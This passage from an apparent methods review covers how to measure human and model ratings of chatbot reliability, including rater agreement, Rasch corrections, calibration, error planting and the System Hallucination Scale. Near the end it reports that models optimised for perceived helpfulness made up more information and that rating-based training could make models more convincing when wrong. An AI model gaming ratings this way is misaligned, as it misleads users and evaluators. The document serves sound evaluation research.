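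In *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (2025), people scored code and output from language models without knowing which model had produced them. The variance between raters was 0.0014, compared with 2.8027 for the error term, and the paper concludes that the raters were highly consistent. This goes too far, because the small variance shows only that the raters' average scores were nearly equal. Two raters can have equal averages and still disagree about every program. The error term would include such disagreement along with real differences in quality between programs, and the paper's statistical model can't separate the two.

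### What averaging cannot remove

As a study grows, every term in the denominator of G shrinks except σ²m, which includes any bias the raters share. Such a bias would arise if two equally accurate models would get equal scores when writing in the same style, but one writes more assertively and every rater gives it 0.15 points more for that.

With the illustrative variances and six fixed prompts, a study with ten raters would typically estimate the gap at 0.15, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, which would be inconclusive. With a thousand raters, the interval would run from 0.13 to 0.17, reflecting a difference that raters do perceive but that is not a difference in accuracy.

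A high G does not rule out bias from assertive writing either. If half the models in a comparison write assertively, and this is unrelated to their other qualities, the bonus for assertiveness adds about 0.0056 to σ²m. G for ten raters and six prompts then rises from 0.65 to 0.71. The bias makes the measurement look better because it would recur if the study were repeated.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar distinction for automated scoring. Averaging within a design reduces random variation, such as differences between versions of a prompt, but only averaging over several designs reduces the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method. Studies with human raters also involve fixed choices, including a single page layout, set of instructions and source of recruits. Repeating part of a study with one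 choice changed, for example with the answers rewritten in a plain style, shows how much the result depends on that choice.

### What the SHS study can separate

In the SHS validation study, each participant rated two chatbots on their own prompts, so the design was not crossed. The factual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.41 (a variance of about 0.17), but we can't tell how much of that variance came from raters and how much from prompts.

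Each participant scored two chatbots. If people who gave one a low score also tended to give the other a low score, something about the person must affect the scores. That could be strictness or a habit of asking hard questions, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Müller and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis within a single system to separate disagreement between participants from differences in what they saw. That would remove the differences between chatbots, but participants with different prompts would still be judging different conversations.

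This problem affects the averages less. Each additional participant adds both a new rater and new prompts, so a larger sample reduces both kinds of random error, even though they cannot be separated.

Müller and colleagues also argue that agreement between raters is not a meaningful property of their scale, because a score records how reliable one person found the answers rather than estimating something external that raters could agree on. A second person who reads the conversation can only report their own impression. Müller and colleagues point out that agreement between raters is not reported for the usability and causability scales either.

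If a participant found the answers unreliable, a second reader's approval does not make that report wrong. But a study that averages scores or compares systems makes a claim about how a wider group of people perceives them. The precision of that claim depends on how much those people differ, and researchers need a second reader's own impression to estimate this. Low agreement would show that the score depends heavily on who is asked, but it would not mean that the questionnaire was defective.

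Some variation between raters is also error. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) distinguishes real differences in how raters interpret a task from lapses of attention and from forced choices, where a rater finds two options reasonable but can pick only one. The argument about self-report applies only to the differences in interpretation. Asking the same people to rate the same conversation again a week later would help estimate the other two sources of variation. Müller and colleagues list the lack of such data as a limitation of their study.

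### Measuring agreement

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. For a single rater, one common version is

ICC = σ²a / (σ²a + σ²r + σ²e)

Here σ²a is the variance between answers, σ²r is the variance in raters' strictness and σ²e is the remaining variance. For the average of *k* raters, researchers divide the last two terms by *k*. According to the October version of the SHS paper, each conversation had only one rater. But calculating the intraclass correlation of 0.72 published for the scale requires at least two raters per conversation, so relying on that figure would be unwise until someone explains the discrepancy.

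In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to rate how trustworthy an average reader would find 180 short texts written by language models. On a five-point scale, one annotator averaged 3.53 and the other 2.75. They gave the same score to 46% of the texts, and the intraclass correlation was 0.39. At that level, reaching 0.90 would require averaging the scores of about 14 raters. *SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models' ratings with people's, also estimates that reaching 0.90 would take 14 raters per item for ratings made out of context, and 25 to 29 for those made in context.

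The annotators' averages differed by 0.78, which is a large gap. If one annotator had rated only model A and the other only model B, A could have led by 0.78 without being any better. A shift of that size in a model's favour on all ten SHS items would improve its total by about 20 points out of 100. Subtracting 0.78 from one annotator's scores would not fully solve the problem, because the disagreement was concentrated in the middle and upper part of the scale.

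Two annotators agreed much more when they only had to choose the more trustworthy of two texts or call a tie. They gave the same verdict on 87% of 200 pairs, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.79. The comparisons and the coefficient were both different here, but the result fits the idea that choosing between texts avoids differences in how strictly annotators rate.

Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's, compares observed disagreement with the disagreement that chance would produce:

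alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Researchers calculate the expected disagreement by pairing ratings at random, regardless of which answer each belongs to. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits studies in which each person rates only some of the answers.

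Correcting for chance can make a large difference. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, but alpha was only 0.60. For one of the models, 13.6% of the answers with a settled verdict were correct. Two people who each approved a random 13.6% of the answers would agree 76% of the time. Chance agreement is also high for very good models. Two raters who each flag a random 5% of answers agree on about 90% of them, with an alpha close to 0.

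*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether chatbots support people's control over their own lives, for example by correcting misinformation or asking clarifying questions. In one part of the study, 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 answers, with about five assessments per answer. Agreement between a crowdworker and the average of the others was 0.32. Agreement between two individual crowdworkers would probably be lower, because an average is steadier than one person's score.

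Agreement between the language model o3 and the crowdworkers' average was 0.58, which the researchers take as support for using o3 as a judge. But they also say that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth, and when the researchers inspected disagreements themselves, they tended to side with o3. If the crowdworkers were often wrong, this score shows only that o3's verdicts resemble theirs.

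Two raters can agree perfectly and still miss many errors. Suppose 20 of 100 answers contain an error. If both raters flag the same ten of these and nothing else, alpha is 1, but they miss half the errors. If each flags a different ten, alpha is about −0.11, but together they find all 20. A researcher who chose the pair with the higher agreement would get the one that finds fewer errors.

### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

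When raters see different answers, researchers can estimate each rater's strictness and adjust for it. A common tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies this version to ratings of summaries:

log(*P*(score *c* + 1) / *P*(score *c*)) = quality − severity − difficulty − threshold

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores. Quality is a property of the text, and severity is a property of the rater. Difficulty is a property of the criterion, since high marks are harder to get on some criteria than on others. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move from one score to the next.

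Suppose a text's quality, minus the difficulty and the threshold between 3 and 4, equals 1. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, the log odds of giving a 4 rather than a 3 are then 1.5, so this rater gives the 4 about 82% of the time when choosing between the two. A strict rater with a severity of +0.5 does so about 62% of the time. The software uses many such ratings to estimate each rater's severity and each text's quality.

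Separating the effect of the model from the effect of the raters requires some overlap in who rates what. If one group of raters sees only model A and another sees only model B, no calculation can show whether A scored higher because it is better or because its raters are more lenient. Some raters must judge answers from both models, or both groups must rate some of the same answers.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) reanalysed 6,312 ratings by 15 people of news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly strict. One of the strict raters also tended to avoid the ends of the scale. The model T5 had the highest raw average. After the scores were adjusted for these rater effects, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written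 summaries.

The new ranking is less convincing than the evidence that raters differ. Most raters had judged all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict rater would have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source, because they could not estimate a single model for all of them. Separate models do not automatically share a zero point, so part of the change in ranking may come from the method. The researchers describe the results as a proof of concept.

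Mixed panels of people and language models also need this kind of check. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used Rasch models to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech, and found systematic differences in severity and use of the scale. But a correction for severity, like anchoring vignettes, can't make up for errors that all the raters miss.

### More raters or more prompts

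If every rating costs the same, a fixed budget buys a fixed number of ratings, and researchers must choose between more raters and more prompts. In a crossed design, G is highest when the ratio of raters to prompts equals σ²mr / σ²mp. With the illustrative variances, this means about four raters for every three prompts, or roughly 18 raters and 13 prompts for 240 ratings per model. If recruiting specialists costs more than writing prompts, the best design has fewer raters and more prompts.

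*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) shows the trade-off in ratings of student essays. A single human rater needed at least four writing prompts per task type to reach the target for consistency, while two raters needed only two. Both designs use four ratings per task type, but students write fewer essays when there are two raters. In a chatbot study, the model writes the answers, so extra prompts mainly add to the raters' work.

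Other research seems to favour many raters per text. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) used patterns of disagreement from real datasets to simulate comparisons between two models, one slightly worse than the other. For a dataset of offensive texts, the researchers needed at least 2,500 ratings to detect the difference reliably when they reduced each text's ratings to a majority verdict, and two raters per text worked best. When they compared the full distribution of opinions, they needed only 1,000 ratings, and 140 raters per text worked best.

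A thousand ratings at 140 per text cover only about seven texts. Seven were enough in the simulation because it made the worse model slightly worse on every text. Real models often fail badly on some prompts and do well on others, and seven prompts could easily miss the failures. The result is still useful for a study of how opinion divides, such as whether 10% or 30% of users would distrust an answer, because a few raters per answer can't show that. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that as many as 100 responses per text can make results more reproducible than fewer responses on more texts.

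These simulations also treated every rating as independent, although most raters judge many texts. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In a dataset of social media comments, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation kept these batches together, the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. A study that reports thousands of ratings from a few dozen people may therefore be much less precise than its margin of error suggests.

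Many studies that ask raters to choose between two answers also collect too few judgments. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) calculates that it takes about 731 judgments to detect a difference between two models when one wins 56% of the comparisons. It advises researchers with 500 or fewer judgments not to treat finding no difference as evidence that the models are equal.

A crossed design is needed to separate the sources of variance, but other designs can compare averages more efficiently. Using the illustrative variances again, suppose 48 raters each judge every model on five prompts that no other rater sees. This also takes 240 ratings per model, but it covers 240 prompts, and G rises from 0.80 to 0.94. Researchers can still estimate how much raters differ in which model they prefer. But because only one rater sees each prompt, they can't tell how much of the remaining error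 comes from prompts that suit one model and how much comes from chance or reactions to single answers. It therefore makes sense to run a small crossed study first and use its results to plan a larger study.

### A minimal crossed design

To compare two models, a first study could use 12 prompts and 20 raters, with every rater judging both models' answers to every prompt. That makes 24 answers per rater and 480 ratings overall. At two and a half minutes per answer, each rater would need an hour and would have time for a few questions about each answer, but not the full SHS. The raters should see the answers in random order without the models' names. If each rater also judges three or four answers a second time, the researchers can estimate how much one person's ratings vary by chance.

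A mixed model can analyse the results. It combines fixed effects, which are specific differences the researchers want to know, with random effects, which describe the spread among raters or prompts drawn from a larger group. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical software R, the model is

`score ~ model + (1 | rater) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | rater:model) + (1 | prompt:model) + (1 | rater:prompt)`

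| Part of the model | What it estimates | What to do if it is large |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The average difference between the two models | Report it with its margin of error |
| Rater | Differences in strictness | Have every rater judge both models |
| Prompt | Differences in difficulty | Use the same prompts for both models |
| Rater and model | Differences in which model raters prefer | Recruit more raters and look for groups with different preferences |
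| Prompt and model | Differences in which model the prompts suit | Add prompts and report results by kind of prompt |
| Rater and prompt | Raters' reactions to particular topics | Check whether some raters lack the relevant knowledge |
| Remainder | Chance and reactions to single answers | Collect more ratings and clarify the questions |

An ordinal version of the statistical model is more suitable for a single Likert item because it doesn't assume that the response options are equally spaced. If a language model words its answers differently each time, researchers should also collect at least two answers per prompt. With only one, they can't tell whether a low rating reflects an unusually poor answer or a prompt that the model handles badly.

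Estimates from such a small study are rough. Even in ideal conditions, a variance estimated from 12 prompts has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to nearly three times the estimate. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work that found that predictions about larger designs are sensitive to the sample used to make them. Researchers should therefore calculate the size of the main study from pessimistic values as well as the best estimates.

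With the illustrative variances, the first study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points out of 100 between the two models. The design with 48 raters and 240 prompts would use the same 480 ratings and have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points.

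## Checking ratings against the truth

A study with 48 raters and 240 prompts can show fairly precisely which of two models people find more reliable, but not which makes fewer errors. To learn that, researchers have to compare the ratings with ground truth and check both calibration and discrimination. Ratings are well calibrated if they are at the right level, so that about 80% of the answers people are 80% sure about are correct. They have good discrimination if correct answers get higher ratings than wrong ones.

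### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a rater reads 20 answers and estimates how likely each is to be correct.

| Rater's confidence | Answers | Correct answers | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 30 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

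This rater's confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. With real data, researchers first sort the estimates into bands, such as 80–100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether people were too confident or not confident enough, so researchers should report that too.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The rater above saw 11 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 30 pairs, the wrong one does in 20, and 49 are ties, so the AUC is (30 + 24.5) / 99, or 0.55.

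A rater can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If a model is right 70% of the time, a rater who gives every answer 70% has an ECE of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5. A rater who gives every correct answer 99% and every wrong one 98% has an AUC of 1, but is far too confident if half the answers are wrong.

The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so researchers can calculate it from a Likert scale. They can't do this with the ECE, because "agree" does not stand for a particular probability. Likewise, an SHS score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the model's claims were right, so researchers can't tell whether the score is too high or too low. To test calibration, they have to ask raters for a probability as well.

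When raters only accept or reject answers, the AUC is (1 + *d* − *f*) / 2, where *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. A rater who rejects 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones has an AUC of 0.85.

Even an AUC well above 0.5 may not be enough in practice. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence has an AUC of 0.71. Discarding its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong also discards 52% of its correct answers.

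### People's confidence and the model's own

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) applied both measures to 301 people in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

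The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which users don't normally see. For an exam question, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option relative to the others. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true".

In the first experiment, 122 participants saw each model's ordinary explanations.

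| Model | AUC of people's estimates | AUC of the model's internal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. They were also too confident about the exam answers. For GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29, whether or not people thought they knew the subject.

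The other 179 participants saw altered explanations. Each answer came with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, along with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the statements with no explanation had about nine. People's confidence rose with the model's stated certainty and with the length of the explanation. But the average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for statements with no explanation, so the extra words made people more confident without helping them spot errors.

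In this experiment, the stated certainty was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model's confidence was low. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both moved closer to the model's.

That result is encouraging, but it was simulated. No participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. With such a chatbot, people might learn to take the hedges seriously or stop noticing them. The matching also didn't improve participants' own answers to the exam questions, since they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one.

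The models are now old, and the questions were unusually hard for them because the researchers had spread the questions across levels of model confidence. The models got only 50–63% right, which strongly affects the ECE. Someone who is 90% sure of every answer has an ECE of 0.40 if the model is right half the time, but only 0.05 if it is right 95% of the time. As models improve, people may therefore appear well calibrated without getting any better at spotting errors. The spread of questions may also have raised the models' AUC, since internal confidence can better separate right answers from wrong ones when it varies widely.

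### Results with newer models

People did about as badly with a newer model, DeepSeek R1, in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026). In that study, 125 high-school graduates judged the model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The last column is calculated from the published acceptance rates.

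| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.53 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.57 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.58 |
| Model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.60 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.60 |

Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides, which led people to accept the fewest wrong answers. But each group had only 25 people, so the differences in AUC could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose problems that participants probably couldn't solve, so the results provide little evidence about raters who know the subject.

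People did better on easier material in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote true and false answers to general questions about subjects such as health, law and finance, and 599 people rated them without seeing which model wrote each one. On a five-point scale, true answers scored about 0.8 points higher for accuracy than false ones. The gap was 0.93 points for people who are comfortable with uncertainty and 0.72 for people who strongly prefer definite answers. But the false answers still averaged about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. The models were told to write these false answers, and the mistakes they make by accident may be harder to spot.

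Agreement with the model may be one reason raters are poor at telling sound answers from flawed ones. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended most on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when its reasoning was flawed. People who agreed with the model more and trusted it more also found fewer errors.

Newer models' stated confidence is not a safe replacement for ground truth either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested eight models on a benchmark of questions with images, and all of them were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 still had a gap of 10.1 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

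### The test proposed for the System Hallucination Scale

Nobody has yet compared SHS scores with a count of errors, but Müller and colleagues have described how to do it. Researchers would log at least 200 conversations under the same protocol as the validation study, with each participant filling in the scale. They would then assess the same conversations in three ways:

- Experts split the answers into single factual claims, check each one and calculate the share that is correct.
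- Annotators check whether cited sources support the passages that cite them.
- Software measures how much the model's answers vary when it gets the same question repeatedly.

Only the first two can provide ground truth. Variation in a model's answers is a sign of uncertainty, but a model that gives the same wrong answer every time will look certain.

Müller and colleagues predict a correlation of at least 0.40 between the total score and the share of correct claims. They also predict that the source dimension will follow citation support more closely than the other dimensions do. If the total score's correlation with accuracy is below 0.20, they would rename or restructure the scale. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a study.

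The scale's developers stated in advance what result would count against it, which is unusual and welcome, but their threshold, a correlation of 0.20, is not demanding. At that correlation, the scores account for 4% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 16% at 0.40. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen conversations will be the more accurate one 63% of the time at 0.40 but only 56% of the time at 0.20, which is too low to be a basis for choosing between two chatbots.

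With 200 conversations, an observed correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.06 and 0.33. A scale with a true correlation of 0.10 would pass about 8% of the time, and one with a true correlation of 0.30 would fail about 7% of the time. The proposal also has no plan for results between 0.20 and 0.40, where the prediction would fail but the scale would keep its name.

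The protocol also makes the test easier, because trick questions create large differences in accuracy between conversations. If accuracy varied only half as much in ordinary use, a correlation of 0.40 would fall to about 0.21, other things being equal. Pooling several chatbots can also raise the correlation. If one chatbot is obviously worse than the rest, scores will correlate with accuracy overall even if users can't tell a good conversation from a bad one with the same chatbot. The researchers should also report the correlation within each chatbot.

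Some problems can make the rating scale look less accurate than it is. Annotators' mistakes weaken its correlation with the share of correct claims, and that share is an imperfect measure of an answer's quality. It gives an invented trial and a wrong page number the same weight, and it doesn't count omissions.

Müller and colleagues also predict that users will overrate systems that present errors confidently, and they consider this their most important prediction. They propose to test it by checking whether the deceptiveness dimension predicts the part of the SHS score that accuracy does not explain. But that dimension makes up a fifth of the score, so it would almost certainly predict some of that part even if confident errors had no special effect. In a better test, annotators who had not seen the participants' answers would rate how confidently the model stated each error.

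### Checking answers claim by claim

The proposed study depends on annotating answers claim by claim, which is the most direct way to establish ground truth for real conversations. Annotators would split the ibuprofen answer into claims such as "regular use can raise blood pressure" and "a 2019 trial found this". They would look for evidence on each claim and mark the claim as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle. Two annotators should work separately, without seeing the users' ratings, and save the evidence so that others can check their verdicts.

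The SHS protocol requires at least six questions per conversation, so 200 conversations could easily contain 12,000 sentences. Checking each sentence once would take 480 hours at the 25 sentences an hour that Jain and colleagues' crowdworkers managed. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two specialists needed only 10–20 seconds to check each claim or action by a research agent, and at that pace the 12,000 sentences would take 33–67 hours. But the specialists had the pages the agent had used in front of them, while someone checking an unsourced claim has to find the evidence first.

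The two specialists agreed well before discussing their verdicts (0.83, corrected for chance) and completely afterwards. Researchers should report the agreement from before the discussion, because raters who settle all their differences will always agree completely.

*DeepFact* (2026) found that verdicts from specialists with doctorate-level knowledge were also unreliable. It tested them by hiding claims with known answers among the claims they were checking. Other projects could use the same method to measure their annotators' error rates. In *DeepFact*, a quarter of the items were hidden claims, and four out of five of those were unsupported, so an annotator who rejected everything would have got 80% of the hidden claims right.

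*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a re-examination of 80 examples on which three of the best automatic checkers had all disagreed with the human label. The label was wrong in 35 of them. These were the hardest cases, so the overall error rate must have been much lower, but the result suggests that someone should recheck the evidence when several independent methods contradict an annotator.

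### Questions with known answers

Researchers can avoid most of this work by asking questions whose answers they already know. Steyvers and colleagues did this, and then only had to decide whether each answer matched the known one. For 336 trivia questions, people and GPT-4o made the same decision 97% of the time.

But such questions have the same weaknesses as any benchmark. They differ from most of what people ask, and models may have seen the answers in training. The reference answers can also be wrong or out of date. A match shows only that the main answer is right, so the ibuprofen answer with the invented trial could be marked correct.

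Some questions have no settled answer, as the three psychiatrists with different clinical philosophies showed. A majority vote would wrongly present a disputed answer as fact. Researchers can instead check the parts that evidence can settle, such as whether a cited guideline exists, and whether the answer mentions that experts disagree. They should leave the rest out of the calculation and report how much they left out. If most of a service's questions have no settled answer, a correlation based on the remainder is weak evidence about the service.

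### Planting errors

To measure what raters notice, researchers can take a correct answer and put an error in it. For example, half the raters might read the ibuprofen answer with a real trial, and the other half might read the same answer with the invented trial. If the researchers assign the versions at random, the difference between the average ratings is the effect of the error. This is a better test of whether raters notice errors than comparing ratings of different answers, which also differ in topic, length and style.

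Gharsallah and colleagues built software that plants errors in correct answers to test automatic fact-checkers. A language model first paraphrases a correct answer. The software then identifies the facts in the answer, removes those that the question gives away, ranks the rest by importance and divides them into four groups. A language model changes one group after another, which gives five versions, each with more errors than the last. The 100 questions produced 500 answers.

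The method can fail when a change does not affect the main answer, which is more likely in a long text. It can also fail when a change creates a contradiction that readers can spot without knowing the subject. In the study's example, the mildest version states that the Fourth of July celebrates the adoption of the Declaration of Independence on August 5. Raters who catch this may still miss a wrong date that fits the rest of the text.

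Planted errors may also differ from the ones a model makes by accident. In Gharsallah and colleagues' study, two evaluators mostly judged the software's errors to be as good as an expert's. But the expert's errors were artificial too, and the evaluators' chance-corrected agreement was only 0.11. Copying the kinds of errors found in the model's real answers is safer. Researchers should also make some harmless edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, to check that raters react to the errors and not to signs of editing.

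Researchers can plant errors in answers to measure how often raters catch them, but this doesn't measure the model's error rate, because the researchers decide how many errors there are. To measure both, they also need to annotate a random sample of real answers.

### Why a model judge is not ground truth

Using another language model to judge answers is much cheaper than paying annotators, and the best current models may well make fewer mistakes than tired people. But the judge's verdict is still a rating and can be wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of treating these verdicts as ground truth, and instead includes the judge's detection and false alarm rates in its estimates. To measure those rates, researchers still need some answers that they have checked against evidence.

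Two sets of ratings can have similar averages but disagree on many individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) had GPT-5.4 and human raters score a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy from 0 to 2. On whether the answers were based on the source text, GPT-5.4's scores averaged 1.67 and the human raters' 1.63, but agreement on individual answers was only 0.40 after correction for chance. On correctness, GPT-5.4 gave higher scores (an average of 1.44, compared with 1.24), and agreement fell to 0.14. These figures don't show whose scores were more accurate.

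A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be inaccurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly related to a human panel's. It also cites evidence that judges favour their own text. If the judge and the model under test have learned the same falsehood, the judge will approve it.

Giving the judge a reference answer helps but does not fully solve the problem. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow the reference when it conflicts with what they learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that the material a judge received mattered more than which of three judges was used, even though the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. A reference helped on questions with a single answer, but for news summaries, adding a correct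 reference summary cancelled most of the benefit of giving the judge the original article.

Splitting answers into claims seems to help models as well as people. Gharsallah and colleagues measured the correlation between automatic scores and the number of planted errors, where −1 would be perfect. Six models that judged whole answers against a reference had correlations of −0.62 to −0.74, compared with −0.82 to −0.87 for methods that checked one claim at a time. None of these models is current, so the advantage may be smaller today.

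A sensible compromise is to let a model help decide which answers people check. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sorts answers by the model's confidence and has people check a random sample from each group. Suppose a model is confident about 900 answers and doubtful about 100. If people find errors in 3% of the confident sample and 40% of the doubtful sample, the estimated error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 40%, or 6.7%. This estimate does not assume that the model's confidence is accurate. Checking only the doubtful answers would miss about 27 errors among the confident ones.

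### Perception as a measure and as a target

Müller and colleagues argue that perceived reliability is worth measuring even if it tracks accuracy poorly. They point out that the System Usability Scale doesn't measure task speed, and that a depression questionnaire records symptoms rather than brain chemistry. Both are useful, and both are named after what people care about.

The comparison is only partly convincing. People with depression know better than anyone how they feel, but a user has no special knowledge of whether a clinical trial took place. The argument therefore justifies using the SHS to study what users believe, but not treating its scores as even a rough measure of accuracy.

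The distinction matters most when a developer tries to raise the score. Users can rate a model as more reliable because it makes fewer errors or because its errors are harder to notice, and the average rating does not show which has happened. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (2025) argues that when benchmarks scored only how coherent or helpful an answer seemed, developers trained models to score well on them, and the models made up more information. Müller and colleagues identify the same risk for their own scale.

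The study by Nahar, Lee and colleagues shows how strong this incentive could be. Besides true and false answers, most participants saw some refusals, such as "I am unable to answer that question". The published averages imply satisfaction scores of about 3.8 for true answers, 3.0 for false ones and 1.4 for refusals, on a scale from 1 to 5. A developer who trained a model on these scores would teach it never to refuse, because even false answers score about twice as high as refusals. When refusals were rare, giving a reason for them raised their score, but only to 1.9.

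Satisfaction differs from perceived reliability, though, and participants did recognise the false answers as less accurate. Refusals also had no detectable effect on participants' overall opinion of the system at the end, including how reliable and trustworthy it seemed. Ratings of a whole conversation, such as the SHS, may therefore discourage refusals less than ratings of single answers do.

Developers who choose explanations by how much users like them can also end up choosing misleading ones. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants found a one-sided argument for the answer helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other type of explanation, but they also accepted the most wrong answers when they saw it.

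To guard against this, Müller and colleagues propose running an automatic accuracy test alongside SHS ratings from at least 30 users and reporting both. If accuracy is high but users find errors hard to recognise, the developer should improve the interface rather than the model. With 30 users and the spread seen in the validation study, the margin of error for the deceptiveness dimension would be about eight points either way on a 0–100 scale, which is small enough to find a large problem but too large to track small changes.

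Developers should also set targets for how well ratings separate correct answers from wrong ones. If an update raises the average rating, they can plant the same errors in answers from the old and new versions and compare the AUCs. A higher rating with a lower AUC suggests that the new version is more convincing when it is wrong.

### Assessing a published study

Readers can check a finished study for many of these problems with AQAT:RoB, a checklist for judging the risk of bias when people evaluate a model's medical answers. Ye, Mitchell and colleagues (2026, *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*) developed it with a panel of 19 people, including clinicians, computer scientists and two patient representatives. Assessors rate the risk as low, high or unclear in each of nine areas, grouped under five headings.

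| Heading | What assessors look for |
|---|---|
| Questions | Where the questions came from, how the researchers selected them and whether they changed them |
| Reference answers | Who wrote them, whether they reflect a real standard and how the researchers chose among several valid ones |
| Model answers | How many answers the model gave to each question and which of them the evaluators saw |
| Evaluators | Whether they suit the quality they rate and whether they knew where the answers came from |
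| Outcomes | Whether the measures fit the study's aim and whether the researchers chose them in advance |

The guidance on evaluators largely matches the advice above on choosing and blinding raters. It includes using separate panels for qualities such as accuracy and empathy, and checking that the blinding worked.

Researchers should decide before the study whether to base the reference answers on a guideline or on a consensus of experts. A reference answer can be biased even if every sentence in it is true. If the researchers write more thorough answers than a doctor would normally give, the model will look worse than it would if compared with ordinary care. If they always pick references with a certain tone or level of detail, they will favour models that write that way.

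In a pilot, four physicians without training in the tool assessed 16 published studies, with two physicians rating each study. The pair gave the same rating 86.1% of the time, or 0.70 after correction for chance. On the selection of model answers, they agreed only 68.8% of the time, or 0.30 after correction. The overall figures were 82.8% and 0.63 before the developers removed two headings in response to peer review. Two of the four physicians had helped to develop the tool, so outside users might agree less.

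The pilot measured agreement but not validity, and nobody has shown that studies with a high risk of bias on this checklist reach wrong conclusions more often. The checklist also leaves out some causes of missed errors. It does not cover how long evaluators had, whether they could look things up, or how many known errors they caught in a test. A study could therefore be rated low risk on every item even if its evaluators never opened a source.

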